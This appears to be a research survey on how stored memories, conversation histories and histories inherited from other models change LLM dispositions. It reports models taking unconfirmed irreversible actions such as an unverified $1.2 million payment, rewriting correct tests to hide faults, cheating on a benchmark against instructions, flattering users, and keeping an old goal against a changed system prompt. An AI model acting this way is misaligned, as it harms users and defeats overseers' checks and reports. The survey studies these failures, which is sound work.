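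The user's character explained very little of the variance in the scores, but who the user is could still matter a good deal. Every character followed the same scripts, with instructions to keep escalating even when the assistant objected. In real life, a lonely retiree and a busy lawyer probably differ most in whether they would start escalating, and the design removes that difference. Four characters are also very few for estimating how much characters vary.

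The much larger share associated with the study's conditions combines the effects of the script, the model and the interaction between them. The script's effect varied widely between models. When the user escalated in all three ways, the score for encouraging attachment, on a scale of 0 to 3, rose by 0.845 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.236 for GPT-5.3 and 0.022 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models from the same developer also scored more alike than models of similar size from different developers, which suggests that the differences come from how each company trains its models.

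The models did not all have the same conversation, though, because the simulated user reacted to their replies and could stop early. With an escalating user, 71 of Haiku's 80 conversations ended because it had repeatedly declined the user's advances, while 74 of Gemini 3 Flash's 80 ended because it had accepted so much that there was nothing left to escalate. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The highest-scoring model's average was 7.1 times the lowest's with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge but only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2, although the two judges ranked the models almost identically.

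### Presenting a test as a conversation

How a tester presents a conversation can change how much weight a model gives to what the user said earlier. Barlark's blog post *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) summarises an experiment on this with nine models and 27,720 test items. The post is a second-hand account written by an AI model, so its figures are less certain than those from the studies themselves.

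In the experiment, a user stated a preference and later revised it. When the user said outright that the preference had changed, the models were almost always right. In other cases, only an event implied the change. To invent an example, a user who likes long bike rides might later mention a broken leg. In these cases, the models were right 2.2 to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. The models did worse than guessing would have because they consistently chose the old preference. Some worked out in their written reasoning what the event meant, but they were no more likely to act on it.

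Accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but the models then began to override preferences users had explicitly stated. A tester who used only the evaluation wording would have concluded that these models rely too much on old statements, and one who used only the conversational wording might have concluded the opposite. The prompt interacted with the accumulated context by changing how the models used it, so neither result alone describes the models' disposition.

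*HorizonBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence about newer models. On 109 test items where a life event was the only sign that the user's preference had changed, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 51.4%. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised the scores to 46.8% and 63.3%, still far below the near-perfect accuracy that Barlark reports. Because both models read the same histories, the gap between them is again evidence of different dispositions.

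Conversational wording does not always matter this much. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether models change their recommendations when a prompt presents the same odds as a possible gain instead of a possible loss. The models did so in 36.8% of comparisons with the original prompts and 34.2% with prompts rewritten as conversation, a difference that chance could explain. With the conversational prompts, the rate was 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o mini. Testers can't know in advance whether the wording will matter, so they have to vary it along with the memory.

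### A profile can preserve a passing state

Users also change from one occasion to the next. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, studied 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts from each user, each in a different forum. Two programs extracted features from each post, and GPT-4o used those features to answer questionnaires about personality, values, motivation and risk as if it had written the post. Depending on the program, 72 to 74% of the variance was between posts by the same person, and only 26 to 28% was between people.

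This is in line with the estimates for everyday behaviour that Bauditz and colleagues cite. But the 72 to 74% includes measurement error, possibly a lot, since the two programs' scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average. Harry and colleagues answer that the two programs' whole profiles of a post, across all 26 scales, correlated .71. As written, though, their formula uses unstandardised scores, so the .71 may partly reflect a pattern that nearly everyone shares.

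Harry and colleagues also found that reward models, which score answers while a developer trains a language model, gave the same answer different scores depending on the user's psychological profile. One reward model scored the answer highest when the user was vulnerable, while another scored it lowest. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore unintentionally give a language model a disposition to treat anxious users differently.

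A stored memory profile that draws on many separate occasions can describe a user fairly well, but one based on a single evening will mostly reflect that evening. If single posts correlate about .27, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averages of three posts would correlate .53, and averages of twenty posts .88. Even two weeks of conversations may be unrepresentative if they fall in an exam period. A student who asked for reassurance every night before an exam might be recorded in the profile as lacking confidence, and a model could still be reassuring them months later, when they wanted criticism.

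## Harmless requests that became harmful memories

A request that a user makes on one bad evening can also affect later, unrelated work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this in six models, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Unlike Jain and colleagues, who used two weeks of real students' conversations, they scripted short, harmless sessions so that they knew what each memory came from and when it should apply.

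In one session, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. The model asked for confirmation, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. The model then saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The model applied the configuration without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

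### What differs between the runs

After each harmless session, the researchers opened a new one and gave the model a different task under one of three conditions: no memory, the raw transcript of the earlier session, or a note the same model had written about that session. They supplied the memory as a message before the task, under a heading that identified it as saved memory. The model could not search for other memories or write new ones.

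The weights, the instructions and the task are the same in every condition, and the researchers decided which runs received a memory. The difference from the no-memory runs is therefore caused by the memory, apart from chance variation, which they reduced by averaging over many runs. Comparing users who leave memory on with users who turn it off would not show this, because the two groups may also make different requests.

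However, "the memory" includes its heading and length as well as its content. The study has no condition with an irrelevant memory, which would serve the same purpose as the synthetic conversations used by Jain and colleagues.

### Writing too broad a rule, or reading one too broadly

Liang and colleagues call the situations in which a preference or procedure applies its scope, and they distinguish three scopes:

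- sc(H), the situations in which the original history H justifies the behaviour
- sc(m), the situations that the memory m covers as worded
- sc_π(m), the situations in which the model π acts on the memory

The trap is any situation x in the third set but not the first. If x is in sc(m), the model has followed a note that was too broad. Otherwise, the model has applied the note to a situation it did not cover.

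In their minimal example, acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other. A full note records (act, c₀). A note that keeps only the gist records (act, ·), with the context left blank. A model that follows notes exactly would act without asking only in c₀ if given the full note, but in every context if given the gist. Its rate of harmful actions would rise from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a task comes from another context. If one task in five came from c₀, that would be 80%. A model that reads notes too broadly could reach 80% even with the full note, in which case better wording would not help.

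A transcript has the same scope as the history it records, so any overgeneralisation it causes must happen when the model reads it. Careless writing alone does not explain the extra harm from a note, because a note is also shorter than a transcript and often phrased as an instruction.

### Permission to skip a question

To test how far a permission spreads, the researchers used 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user objected in one of six ways, giving 120 sessions per model. The later scenarios were far more serious. A model rated their stakes at a median of 9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2 for the chores.

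In 200 of the scenarios, inspecting the files would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal the problem. The operator always instructed the model to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary question or check less than 1% of the time. With notes in memory, they did so in 66 to 81% of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 35 to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the kind of scenario. The notes came only from coding chores but had about as much effect in everyday situations, such as cancelling a care visit. The models also skipped checks they could have run on their own, even though the users had only asked them to stop interrupting.

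These are the rates of unsafe actions for all five Claude models in the 200 scenarios that called for a question:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Reading alone can cause the failure, since Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in a third of runs after reading an accurate record of a minor chore. Transcripts had their strongest effect in batch tasks, where the model applied a list of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, one of them harmful. In these tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of runs, whether its memory was a transcript or notes. In the other scenarios, notes produced 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues cannot yet explain why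 batch tasks are different.

### Auditing the notes

A company might try to find the dangerous notes by reading them. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the instructions behind them, using a scale from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people). The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

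The ratings predicted behaviour poorly, though. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at level 4. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94% of theirs, but its notes still increased unsafe actions in both coding and everyday scenarios.

In a further test, the researchers put an unrelated profile of the user into the memory file before the harmless session. With the longest profile, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that did state a standing rule were about as harmful as before, so the fall must have come from the notes that didn't. For this model, whether a note reads as a lasting rule may matter more than how much it permits. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no consistent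 reduction.

### Kindness and rigour

The next experiment partly makes up for the lack of an irrelevant memory by using two kinds of memory that should push a model in opposite directions. In some sessions, a user described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. In others, the user had suffered because earlier feedback failed to point out errors, and was tired of reassurance. Later, the models commented on the user's mathematical solutions and arguments, graded olympiad proofs, and chose the better of two poems, one of which the user had written.

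After requests for kindness, all five Claude models became more likely to choose the user's poem when it was the weaker one, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 went from 21% to 55%. The effect on mathematics was smaller, with Sonnet 4.6 missing the error in 29% of incorrect solutions, up from 22%. After requests for rigour, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. When the user's poem was the stronger one, Opus 4.7 chose it in 24% of pairs, down from 55%.

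The content of the notes must have determined the direction of the change, because if the heading or a longer context had made the models more agreeable, notes about rigour should have had the same effect as notes about kindness. The heading could still have affected the size of the change.

The poem test may exaggerate the problem a little. The model had to answer with a single letter, so the only way to be kind was to change the verdict. In an ordinary conversation, it could have praised the user's poem and still chosen the other one.

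### Repairing a test that was right

Memories of a correct procedure can also do harm. In another set of harmless sessions, a test failed because developers had deliberately changed a program without updating the test. The model could not edit the program, so the right fix was to change the test. After ten such sessions, the model's note often recommended changing the test as a general procedure.

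The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 cases, so that the program was broken and the test was right. One program, for example, gave unknown users administrator rights. In 77% of runs with its notes, Opus 4.7 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 12% of runs without memory. The models usually did this by rewriting the expected answer to match the faulty output.

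The score depends only on what the model did to the test. In one published run, Opus 4.7 told the user that the permission check had a security bug but changed the test anyway. That is still a bad repair, but it is less deceptive than changing the test without mentioning the bug.

Another experiment used ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. With notes from the ten harmless repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

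The benchmark's instructions forbid changing the tests. In one run, Opus 4.8 followed the instructions at first and wrote that its notes were about a different kind of project. After a failed submission, it treated the case as matching its notes and edited the test. In another run, Sonnet 5 dismissed the prohibition as boilerplate. A model may therefore follow an explicit instruction in the prompt at the start of a task, then follow its memory instead when it gets stuck.

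### Alike without memory, different with it

Without memory, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 acted unsafely in about 1% of the scenarios or fewer, so they would have looked equally careful in a conventional safety test. With notes from the same scripted chores in memory, their rates ranged from 5% to 80%. This is stronger evidence that sensitivity to memory is itself a disposition than Jain and colleagues had, because the models in their study started with very different rates of sycophancy, some already too high to rise much.

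A model can be very sensitive to one memory and hardly at all to another. This table gives the increase with notes, in percentage points:

| Model | Unsafe actions | Tests changed to hide a fault | Cheating on ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +80 | +67 | +4 |
| Opus 4.7 | +53 | +65 | +19 |
| Sonnet 5 | +30 | +79 | +16 |
| Opus 4.8 | +14 | +36 | +45 |
| Fable 5 | +4 | +5 | +1 |

Opus 4.8 was much less affected than Sonnet 4.6 in the first column and much more affected in the last. These profiles look like if-then signatures, but the study did not test whether they recur with a second set of notes. The last two columns are based on only six notes per model. Opus 4.8 hid faults in 8% of runs after five harmless sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, so one or two unusual notes may strongly affect the results. The published intervals for these tests do not account for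 variation between notes.

The ImpossibleBench figures should be read with care because the researchers counted any run that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating. By this measure, four of the models cheated in 28 to 30% of runs without memory. Among finished runs, however, the rates were 30% for Sonnet 5, 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and 88% for Opus 4.7, so the models already differed without memory. With memory, Fable 5's rate among finished runs rose from 22% to 34%, which makes it look less immune. Finished runs are not an entirely fair comparison either, because memory affects which runs finish.

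### Who wrote the note and who read it

Fable 5 may have done well because it writes careful notes or because it resists careless ones. Each model read only its own notes, and neither the paper nor its appendices include a test in which one model reads another's. But when the models read transcripts, which involve no note-writing, Fable 5 acted unsafely only 2% of the time, compared with 33% for Sonnet 4.6. At least some of its resistance therefore seems to come from how it responds to what it reads.

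*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) includes the missing test, but for the usefulness of memories, not their safety. Two models each served as both writer and reader. For summaries and structured notes, the study ruled out effects larger than 0.038 on its measure of usefulness, both from which model wrote the memory and from whether the writer and reader belonged to the same model family. But memories in these two formats were almost useless, so a better writer had little to improve.

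### What a memory system leaves out

Other benchmarks vary the memory system instead of the model. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defended a misconception or a dubious moral rule. Models then answered a related question, either with the whole conversation in context or with short statements that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any context, it switched to the user's view 6% of the time when given the full conversation and 41% of the time when given statements from a system called Mem0. Those statements averaged only 47 tokens per question, so a longer context cannot explain the increase.

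They also varied the content and the surrounding wording separately, which gave these rates of sycophancy on moral questions:

| Content | Minimal wording | Wording that presents it as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted statements | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Extraction added 10 to 15 percentage points and the memory wording added 4 to 9, so most of the harm occurs when the system writes the memory. Mem0 tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's statements with a summary of both sides, sycophancy fell from 41% to 13%.

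The models also followed stored beliefs that were correct. With Mem0, 87% of initially wrong moral answers became right when the user's recorded view was right. The apparent disposition to flatter may be partly a more general tendency to rely on whatever is in memory.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models ready-made memories and ran the control that *The Memory Trap* lacks. When they replaced the memories that matched each question with irrelevant ones from another test, sycophancy fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

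Pulipaka and colleagues' main result, a median sycophancy rate of 97%, is a poor guide to ordinary use. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the tests when judged on a single answer and 59% under the three-answer rule.

Even accurate, relevant memories can make an assistant's answers wrong. *Memadapter* (2026) selected only such memories from PersistBench and two similar benchmarks, *MemTrapBench* (2026) and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026). Accuracy fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it. Memory made 19.4% of the previously right answers wrong, and in every case the new answer followed the memory.

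### When the agent decides what to save

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 16 models decide whether to save a user's doubtful claim. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by stating an opinion as fact.

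This gap is weaker causal evidence than the one in *The Memory Trap* because nobody assigned the notes. An agent may be more likely to save a claim it already tends to accept, and it would then repeat that claim even without a note. Comparing only runs of the same task reduces the gap to 28.4 points but cannot rule out this explanation.

In an experiment with MiniMax M3, Mao and colleagues firmly told the agent not to save such claims. In one of the two agent programs they tested, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. If saving a claim really raised reliance by 32.5 points, the 8.6-point drop in saving should have reduced reliance by only about 3 points, half the actual drop. The instruction probably had other effects too. For example, the agent less often recorded the claim as a settled fact or lasting preference.

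The program around the model also made a large difference. GLM-5.1 relied on the claims in 69.6% of runs in one program and 20.7% in the other. The weights were the same, so a tester who used only one program could easily mistake the program's effect for the model's disposition.

### Possible remedies and longer histories

Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record who gave a permission and for which task, or having the software ask the user before a remembered preference allows an irreversible action, but they tested neither remedy. Simply loading fewer memories has a drawback. When Pulipaka and colleagues loaded only memories that closely resembled the question, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the relevant tests, up from 20%.

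The percentages in *The Memory Trap* don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers invented most of the scenarios and deliberately chose tasks outside the memory's proper scope. Nearly all the evidence comes from one family of models. The histories were very short, and the program loaded the whole memory each time, whereas many deployed assistants search through months of notes.

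Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied longer histories of routine office work. They saved copies of an agent's memory at several stages and gave the agent the same requests with each copy. They attributed a failure to the memory only if the agent failed with it, behaved safely without it, and used unsafe content that they could trace to it. Such failures became more common as the memory grew.

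Counting failures over time would not have shown whether memory caused them. When an agent worked through 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, its failures accumulated even without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Putting the same requests to each saved copy removes this problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shuffled the history and concluded that its accumulated content mattered more than its order.

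## Giving one model another model's history

The memory experiments changed what a model read without changing its weights. A tester can also keep the history and replace the model. Suppose the payment company's assistant has skipped the tests in twenty sessions, and the company then switches to a new model that reads the record of all twenty. If the new model runs the tests, the habit probably depended on the old model's weights. If it skips them too, the record may be enough to keep the habit going.

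A transplant gives one agent another's history, memory or instructions. It needs three measurements: the old model with its own history, the new model with its own history, and the new model with the old model's history. Without the second measurement, we can't tell whether the new model would have skipped the tests anyway. Swapping persona prompts or short notes works on the same principle, but a full history also contains many examples of how the earlier model worked.

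### Habits that follow the history

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open-weight models in *New Model, Old Habits*. They paired a small Qwen model (Qwen3.5-4B) with a large one (Qwen3.5-27B), the small Qwen with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the large Qwen with Gemma 4 31B, then gave each model in a pair the other's history.

Each task was a series of linked sessions. In the shopping task, the agent bought six compatible products, one per session, from a shared budget. In the travel task, each session added a traveller whose plans depended on the others', for example by joining someone's dinner. In the search task, the agent answered a chain of questions leading up to one hard question. One model, the source, handled the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. Then the other model, the recipient, took over and read what the source had written, including its step-by-step reasoning.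 The study used open-weight models because the providers of the main commercial models do not release this reasoning in full.

The researchers counted habits such as how many words a model used in a product search. For a source X and a recipient Y, they calculated a normalised shift:

π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

Here v_X and v_Y are each model's average with its own history, and v_X→Y is the recipient's average with the source's history. A shift of 0 means the recipient behaved as it usually does, 1 means it behaved like the source, and a negative value means it moved away from the source.

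With their own histories, the small Qwen used 3.82 words per search and the large one 8.18. When the small model inherited the large one's history, its average rose to about 7.9 words, so the shift was 4.1 / 4.36, or .94. In the other direction the shift was .85, which means the large model's searches shrank to about 4.5 words. We can arrange the four averages as a small crossed design:

| Words per search | Small model's history | Large model's history |
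|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Large model | 4.5 | 8.2 |

Changing the history changes the average by about four words, while changing the model changes it by less than one. The history accounts for about 98% of the variance in these four numbers, calculated the same way as for the word ratings.

The weights still matter. Both models did the same tasks with the same software, so their histories differ mainly because different weights produced them. The history then sustained the difference, as happened with the payment assistant's own note.

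Choi and colleagues call this behaviour transfer, but the transfer was not always so complete. The small Qwen ended 17% of its shopping sessions without buying anything, compared with 1% for the large one. When either model was given the other's history, the figure was about 14 or 15%. Only the large model with its own history reliably bought something, so the result reflects an interaction between weights and history.

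Claude Fable 5.1 suggested candidate habits, and the researchers mostly kept those that clearly distinguished the two Qwen models and were stable from session to session, so the habits were not a random sample either. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

### How much performance changed

The recipients' success rates changed too. In the shopping task, the small Qwen completed 12.9% of its remaining sessions correctly with its own history and 47.5% with the large model's. The large Qwen's rate fell from 62.1% to 28.7% when it was given the small model's history.

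Three pairs, two directions and three tasks give 18 such comparisons. Across them, the performance gap between source and recipient had a correlation of .93 with the change in the recipient's performance. Subtracting the recipient's baseline from both quantities tends to inflate their correlation, but it could not produce changes of more than 30 points.

A correlation shows how closely the points follow a line but not how steep the line is. A line fitted to the study's published scores has a slope of about 0.49, so a recipient typically moved about halfway towards the source's performance. Search length moved further, which is plausible because a small model can copy the length of a good search more easily than the judgement behind it.

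A simpler explanation for the change in performance is that inheriting a series of correct purchases may make the next one easier, whatever the model's habits. To test this, Choi and colleagues kept only the cases in which the recipient's own history and the inherited one had the same successes and failures in every earlier session, and the correlation was still .91.

This rules out the number or order of earlier successes as the full explanation, but they did explain part of the effect. In the matched cases, the slope fell from 0.49 to about 0.38 by the same calculation. The large Qwen's loss in the shopping task shrank from 33.4 to 14.5 points, and DeepSeek's loss in the travel task shrank from 13.4 to 0.6 points.

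Matched histories can still differ in other ways. Two models may both buy the wrong product, but one may spend far more of the budget on it. Two correct sessions may also differ in how much useful information the model wrote down, such as a running total of its spending.

The matched cases are also unusual. One Qwen succeeds in 13% of sessions and the other in 62%, so they rarely produce the same results, and only 45 of the 150 shopping series contributed to the comparison between them.

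### Removing the reasoning or summarising the sessions

If the recipient copies habits from the history, removing examples of those habits should weaken its copying. Choi and colleagues tested this by either deleting the source's reasoning but keeping its actions and their results, or replacing each session with a summary. For the small Qwen's search length, the shift fell from .94 to .44 without the reasoning and to −.17 with summaries. For the large Qwen, it fell from .85 to .70 without the reasoning and to .46 with summaries.

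The effect on performance depended on which model was stronger. These are average success rates over the three tasks, in per cent:

| Source and recipient | Recipient's own history | Full inherited history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Small Qwen to DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
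| DeepSeek to small Qwen | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries recovered part of what the stronger models had lost. For the small model, either kind of editing removed most of the benefit of a good history. The small model may have lost good examples to imitate or facts that the source model had worked out in its reasoning, and the study cannot separate these two explanations.

The shift is also less reliable when the format of the history changes. In the search task, the small Qwen normally made about 3 searches per session and the large one about 4. With summaries, both made roughly 8 to 10, probably because they were reacting to having a summary. The formula gives a shift of 4.04 for the small model and −3.93 for the large one, which would misleadingly suggest that the small model moved far past the source's behavior and the large one moved sharply away from it. Giving each model a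 summary of its own history would provide the missing baseline.

The choice of which model writes the summaries also matters. In this study, the large Qwen wrote all of them, so it sometimes read its own account of another model's work. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026), two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, wrote notes on the same invented histories and answered factual questions from both sets of notes. With Qwen's notes, both models answered about 47% of the questions correctly. With Llama's notes, Llama scored 38% and Qwen 34%. Recall depended mainly on which model wrote the notes, because a reader can't recover a fact that the writer left out.

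Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, separated the written history from the work already done, which matching could not do. Their agents fixed bugs in real software. When one model took over from another, the researchers always kept the edited files but deleted the transcript in some runs. They used commercial models, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. These are the percentages of bugs fixed:

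| Takeover | With the transcript | Without the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Opus after Haiku | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Sol after Luna | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Haiku after Opus | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| Luna after Sol | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The files were the same in both columns, so the transcript must have made the difference. The stronger models did better without the weaker model's transcript, even though it contained information about the task, so lost information can't explain the result. They may have copied the weaker model's poor working habits or believed its wrong conclusions about the bug. Either would be an effect of context, but only copying habits would be behaviour transfer.

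### Taking over from an agent that has lost its goal

An inherited history can also affect an agent's goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation where the agent manages a hedge fund's portfolio. The system prompt told it to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. News reports and messages from stakeholders then urged it to care about the environment. The profitable stocks were never the low-emission ones, so departures from the original goal were easy to measure.

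At each step, the researchers calculated

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (G − W) / T

Drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − W)/T, where G is the money in stocks that fit the goal, W is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. Drift is 0 if all the money is in stocks that fit the goal and 1 if it is all in stocks that conflict with it. If $8 million of a $10 million budget is in stocks that fit and $2 million is in stocks that conflict, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2.

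GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted under the pressure. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps on their own. Each of these five models then took over after step 30 of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued for ten steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. With step-by-step reasoning on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to zero drift.

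Some of this difficulty comes from the measure, which covers everything the agent owns. A model that inherits the wrong stocks starts with a high score and has to sell them to lower it. In a related test, the operator's instructions were to minimise emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini missed the switch, and many of the models that took over from it pursued profit with new money but kept the stocks they had inherited. In the longer version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps.

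The system prompt also affected recovery. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence explaining that the agent should use its whole budget, including money it had already invested. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently after taking over with that sentence in the prompt, but did not fully recover without it. Most other models changed little. A tester using only the vaguer prompt would have attributed GPT-5-mini's incomplete recovery to its weights or inherited history, when the unclear instruction was partly responsible.

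All the models took over the same GPT-4o-mini run, so one unusual history could have affected every result. The run also combined another model's writing with a bad example. Separating their effects would have required a GPT-4o-mini run that kept to the goal.

The results also depended on the task. When the agents managed an emergency room queue with instructions to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over under pressure. That task involved simpler decisions and fewer tools, but the researchers did not establish which difference mattered.

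### A goal that changes during the run

In another experiment, each model continued its own history. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. A model passed if its average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8 over the next ten steps.

The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched when the prompt told them to do the opposite of pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing it. Their own earlier conduct seems to have outweighed the current instruction, so a history can strongly influence a model even when no other model wrote it.

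With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude usually noticed the new goal. The model was the same with reasoning on or off, so resistance to a history depends on how the operator runs the model as well as on its weights.

A simple test of obedience to the system prompt did not predict these results. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was among the models most affected by inherited drift. Gemini usually followed the user in that test but switched goals easily when the system prompt changed.

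The researchers ran these tests between December 2025 and February 2026, and newer models have since superseded all six. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. Later generations are being replaced too. In *Scheduled for Retirement*, the hosting company T-Systems recommends moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna and from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-5.1's resistance to an inherited history is therefore not evidence that a current GPT model would resist one.

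### What differences between recipients show

As with the students' conversation histories, if models continue the same history differently, that suggests a difference in their weights or settings. Neither GPT-5.1 nor Qwen3-235B had drifted on its own, but when each inherited a drifting portfolio, GPT-5.1 consistently corrected it and Qwen3-235B did not.

Short memories that no model wrote can also affect models differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and three invented memories of resisting pressure at work. Compliance with workplace rules rose by 5.8 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B and hardly changed in the other two.

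If every model follows the history, the result is ambiguous in the same way as the last row of Kelley's table. The history may be a strong situation, or the models may share a disposition to continue whatever pattern they find in their context.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried to separate the influence of the history's writer from the recipient's susceptibility. They had nine models write the early turns of conversations and had each of the nine write the final turn. They then split the change in score:

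Δ_A→B = μ + α_A + β_B + ε_AB

Δ is the change in B's score when A, instead of B, wrote the earlier turns. μ is the average change, α is the writer's influence, β is the recipient's susceptibility, and ε is whatever is specific to that pair, plus noise. Together, α and β explained 70% of the variance on a test of answering questions about a passage and 74% on a test of following instructions.

Models' susceptibility to another model's history correlated only about .2 between the two tests, while their influence as writers of that history correlated about .6. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the low correlation is a reason not to describe a model as generally easy or hard to sway. Susceptibility also depends on how well the recipient does alone. GPT-5-nano's success at following instructions rose by 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns, and a model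 with fewer failures would have had less room to improve.

### Why an inherited history is unusual

An assistant normally reads earlier replies that its own weights produced. After a swap, it reads another model's replies in their place. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), five models each read their own and one another's answers to the same questions. Each model's uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy, was lowest when it read its own answers.

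A model that is less sure how to continue may be more easily influenced by the examples in its context, so a swap could exaggerate the effect a history normally has. The study didn't measure whether models copied habits, so this is only a possibility. A model might also discount text it recognises as someone else's. The gap in uncertainty was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain why the small Qwen, with 4 billion, copied long searches so closely.

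More basically, a swap may greatly overstate how far a model's own history normally moves it. In ordinary use, the history mostly agrees with what the model would do anyway, because the same weights produced it. A swap deliberately introduces a history that conflicts with what the model would do, and Menon and colleagues chose theirs because it had gone wrong. The small Qwen would seldom build up a history full of eight-word searches on its own. The shift of .94 shows how far such a history can move it.

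A model's own history can still lead it to repeat a mistake. When Choi and colleagues gave DeepSeek a series of physics problems, it sometimes reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning. Replacing DeepSeek's history with the small Qwen's reduced its unfinished sessions from 15.2% to 6.3% and raised its success rate from 44.9% to 52.7%. Nearly all the improvement came from cases where DeepSeek's own history already contained an unfinished session. This suggests that DeepSeek had been repeating its own mistake, though the experiment used only 20 series of problems.

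## Exchanging instructions and memories between agents

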